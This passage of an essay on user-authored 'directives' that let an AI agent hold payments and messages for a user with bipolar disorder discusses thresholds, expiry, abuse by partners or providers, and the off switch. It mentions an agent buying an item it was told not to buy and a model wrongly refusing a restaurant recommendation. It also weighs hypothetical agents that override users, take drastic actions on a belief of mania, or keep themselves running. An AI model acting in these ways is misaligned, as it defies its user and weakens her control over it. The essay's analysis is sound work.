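The one-day threshold is so low that the agent may not need to assess Dana that night. If she is unwell on 10% of days and lacks capacity on two thirds of those, *p* is about 7% before the agent reads anything she has typed. Her history alone then justifies a one-day hold on every large payment to a stranger.

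The formula assumes that intervening always prevents the loss, but a manic Dana may be just as determined the next day. If a one-day hold saves the money only one time in five, *L* shrinks to a fifth and the threshold rises to 200/3,800, or about 5%, which is still below 7%. A refusal that always worked would be better than this hold only if *p* were above about 38%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that handing a decision to someone else is most useful before an irreversible step. A hold is therefore most useful before the money is gone, even if the agent knows little at that stage.

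Refusing at 34% would mean overruling someone who probably has capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption that adults can decide for themselves. The formula only helps the agent choose among the responses Dana has authorized, using costs she sets, so it can't give the agent permission to refuse. She might reasonably set the cost of a refusal so high that the agent would almost never refuse, or not authorize refusal at all.

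### How the directive ends

Each hold should end automatically, without anyone having to determine that Dana has recovered. The directive should expire too. In Sim and colleagues' workshops, one participant wanted an agent that would accompany her through life like a "buddy" as her priorities changed, but she also liked the stability of a fixed legal document. A directive that stays fixed for a year and then needs renewal offers some stability and some room for change. The agent should ask about renewal a month or two early, so that Dana isn't deciding in the middle of an episode.

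Cancellation is harder, because if it takes effect immediately, she can cancel at 3 a.m. and send the money a minute later. A week's notice would stop that, but in a month-long episode she could give notice and wait. A longer notice period would protect her better during mania but would be more oppressive if she had simply changed her mind. She could choose the period herself, up to a limit, and a clinician who found that she had capacity could end it early. This would still not meet the UN disability committee's demand that people be free to end such arrangements at any time.

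### Dana's directive

After her last episode, Dana might write the following.

| | Large payments | Messages to her former partner | Other actions that are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | More than $2,000 in 24 hours, to anyone new | Every message | Resigning, ending a lease, permanently deleting files |
| Trigger | The amount | The hour, from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. | The kind of action |
| Response | Hold for a day, then until noon | Hold until 10 a.m. | Hold for two days |
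| Longer hold | Three more days if her sister confirms an episode, then only if a clinician finds she can't decide | None | None |
| Exceptions | Rent, and $500 that she can send at once | Emergencies | Deadlines she mentioned beforehand |

At 3 a.m. Dana orders the transfer. The agent tells her that it is holding the money under the rule she set, and offers to send $500 now. It doesn't argue about whether she is well. The hold lasts until noon the next day, because a 24-hour hold would end at 3 a.m. The agent then asks what she wants. If she still wants to invest and nobody has confirmed an episode, the agent sends the money. If her sister recognizes the signs Dana listed, the hold lasts three more days. After that, it continues only if a clinician finds that she can't make this decision, with a new assessment each week.

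This could fail because her sister may be traveling and a clinician may have no appointments for two weeks. But an automatic month-long hold would keep her from using her savings on many days when she is capable of deciding what to do with them. If the venture closes to investors at dawn, she loses the chance to invest, a risk she accepted when she wrote the rule.

The agent holds the user's drunken message because of the hour and the recipient, so it never has to judge whether she is drunk. The rule therefore also misses a message she sends after drinking at lunch. In the morning, the agent shows her the held message, and she can send, edit or delete it.

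Her general clause covers the resignation. If she still wants to leave after two days, the agent sends the letter, even if she is still grieving. If she never wrote that clause, the agent shouldn't invent one from her rule about money. It could ask once whether she would like to wait, and then do as she says.

### Partners and companies

A controlling partner could use these arrangements to trap Dana. He might stand over her while she writes the directive, name himself as the person who confirms her episodes, and report an episode whenever she tries to pay the deposit on a flat of her own. London and Heidari count coercion and domination among the ways an AI system can wrong the people it deals with, and an agent that enforced this directive would be doing both.

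Letting Dana remove him instantly would help her escape, but it would also let her remove her sister on the first night of an episode. Trusted Contact allows instant removal but then notifies the removed person, which could be dangerous if that person is violent. A directive could instead limit what the confirmer can do. In Dana's version, her sister can add three days to a hold but can't read Dana's messages, start a payment or block a smaller one. Dana could also exempt payments for housing, travel, a phone and legal advice. Having witnesses with no interest in her money at the signing would help too. Hawaii's bill on psychiatric directives similarly bars relatives and heirs from witnessing. These safeguards might not work, because someone who can make her sign can probably make her lie to the witnesses.

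The company behind the agent has different motives, and might write a default directive that delays payments to its competitors or make a hold on canceling Dana's subscription look like a safeguard. When Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, none bound the provider to defined duties of loyalty to the user. A provider that offers directives should therefore let only the user add a category, and should keep no power to extend a hold. Warner's draft would also require agents to keep real-time records and show them to users on request. Dana could use these records after an episode to check whether the agent had delayed her payments to one shop more often than to another.

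### Other agents and other people

At 3:05 a.m. Dana can get around her directive by opening her bank's app or signing up for a different agent that doesn't have it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) shows why other services wouldn't know about her limit. In its example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer sees only a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy stays with the company that runs the agent.

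Luitel proposes that the provider turn the user's instruction into a signed record of the limits she approved, which the retailer checks before the sale. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can already record such limits for use in a dispute, though it doesn't specify who bears the loss. If Dana's bank enforced one of these limits, another agent couldn't get around it. The record needn't reveal the reason for the limit, since anyone worried about fraud might choose a rule like "No transfers over $2,000 to new payees without a day's wait."

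But a limit that stays in place when she changes agents is harder to escape, which matters if it was a mistake or a partner imposed it. Self-binding also conflicts with one aim listed in the official title of the AI AGENT Act, reducing the cost of switching between online services. A reasonable compromise might be for the bank to enforce only short holds on large transfers. Dana could then change agents whenever she liked without losing the protection she most needs.

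Other people can lose out too. The venture's founder may have hired someone on the strength of Dana's promise, and her landlord may need an answer about the lease. The agent shouldn't tell them that she is ill or let them think that a held payment has gone through. It could say that the payment isn't authorized yet and when it expects an answer. Anyone who relies on a conditional power takes a risk. In the Kentucky case, Doolin lost her interest in the trust because nobody had obtained a letter from Miller's doctor.

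A thief who broke into Dana's account could also write a directive that locked her out of her savings, so a new directive should take effect only after she has been notified and a few days have passed. The hold on large payments would slow the thief down too.

### An agent with permission to ignore its user

People usually correct an agent by giving it a new instruction. Dana's directive requires the agent to disregard certain new instructions, so if the directive is badly written, it could stop her from correcting a real mistake.

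Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, uses Odysseus to argue that an AI system must allow people to revise its rules but shouldn't honor every request to do so. Chang holds that refusing a request protects a person's agency when something will predictably capture the person making it. That reasoning fits Dana's own rule, because she identified the danger herself, but it would be alarming as a general policy. P insists when manic that he is well, but so would anyone whose agent had wrongly decided that they were ill, so an agent that treated such protests as symptoms could never learn that it was wrong.

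The agent therefore has to have a closed list of orders it may disregard, and treat Dana like any other user when an action isn't on it. In Greenwood's results, a model refused to recommend a restaurant because its list of approved vendors contained only shops, which suggests that a model may not apply such a list correctly by itself. This is another reason to have a separate program apply the directive, and to let the model handle everything else without being told to watch for mania.

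Permission to act is more dangerous than permission to wait, but it has good uses. Dana can tell the agent to pay her rent and send her mother $200 every month whatever state she is in, because she has specified these actions exactly and would want them on any day. If she lost capacity for good, she would need a document that gave durable authority. The risk is greater if the agent believes she is manic and so cancels her flights, writes to her employer or moves her savings to an account she can't reach. If it is wrong, it has done something she didn't ask for that day, and she may not find out that her flights are cancelled until she gets to the airport.

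A directive should rarely let an agent do more than block or delay. The exceptions could be routine payments that the user has fixed in advance and a message to someone she has named. For anything else, the Kentucky approach seems right, with a narrow trigger that a human has to confirm in writing. Even then, a human attorney is probably a better choice than an agent, because an attorney can call her and notice if she sounds well.

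A directive also shouldn't limit Dana's power to switch the agent off. It has little need to, because the agent can't send the $18,000 while it is off, and the hold can continue from where it stopped when she turns the agent back on. If she goes to her bank instead, a limit that the bank enforces still applies. A directive conflicts with the off switch only if it relies on the agent to do something, such as watch her messages or pay her rent. Her bank can pay the rent by standing order. Losing the monitoring during an episode matters, but an agent that could keep itself running by deciding its user was unwell would be much worse, especially if it was the agent that had malfunctioned.

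Before an episode, Dana could still ask the agent to send her sister a one-line message whenever Dana switches it off at night, much as ChatGPT notifies a trusted contact that the user has removed them. The agent would send the message and shut down immediately, without waiting for a reply.
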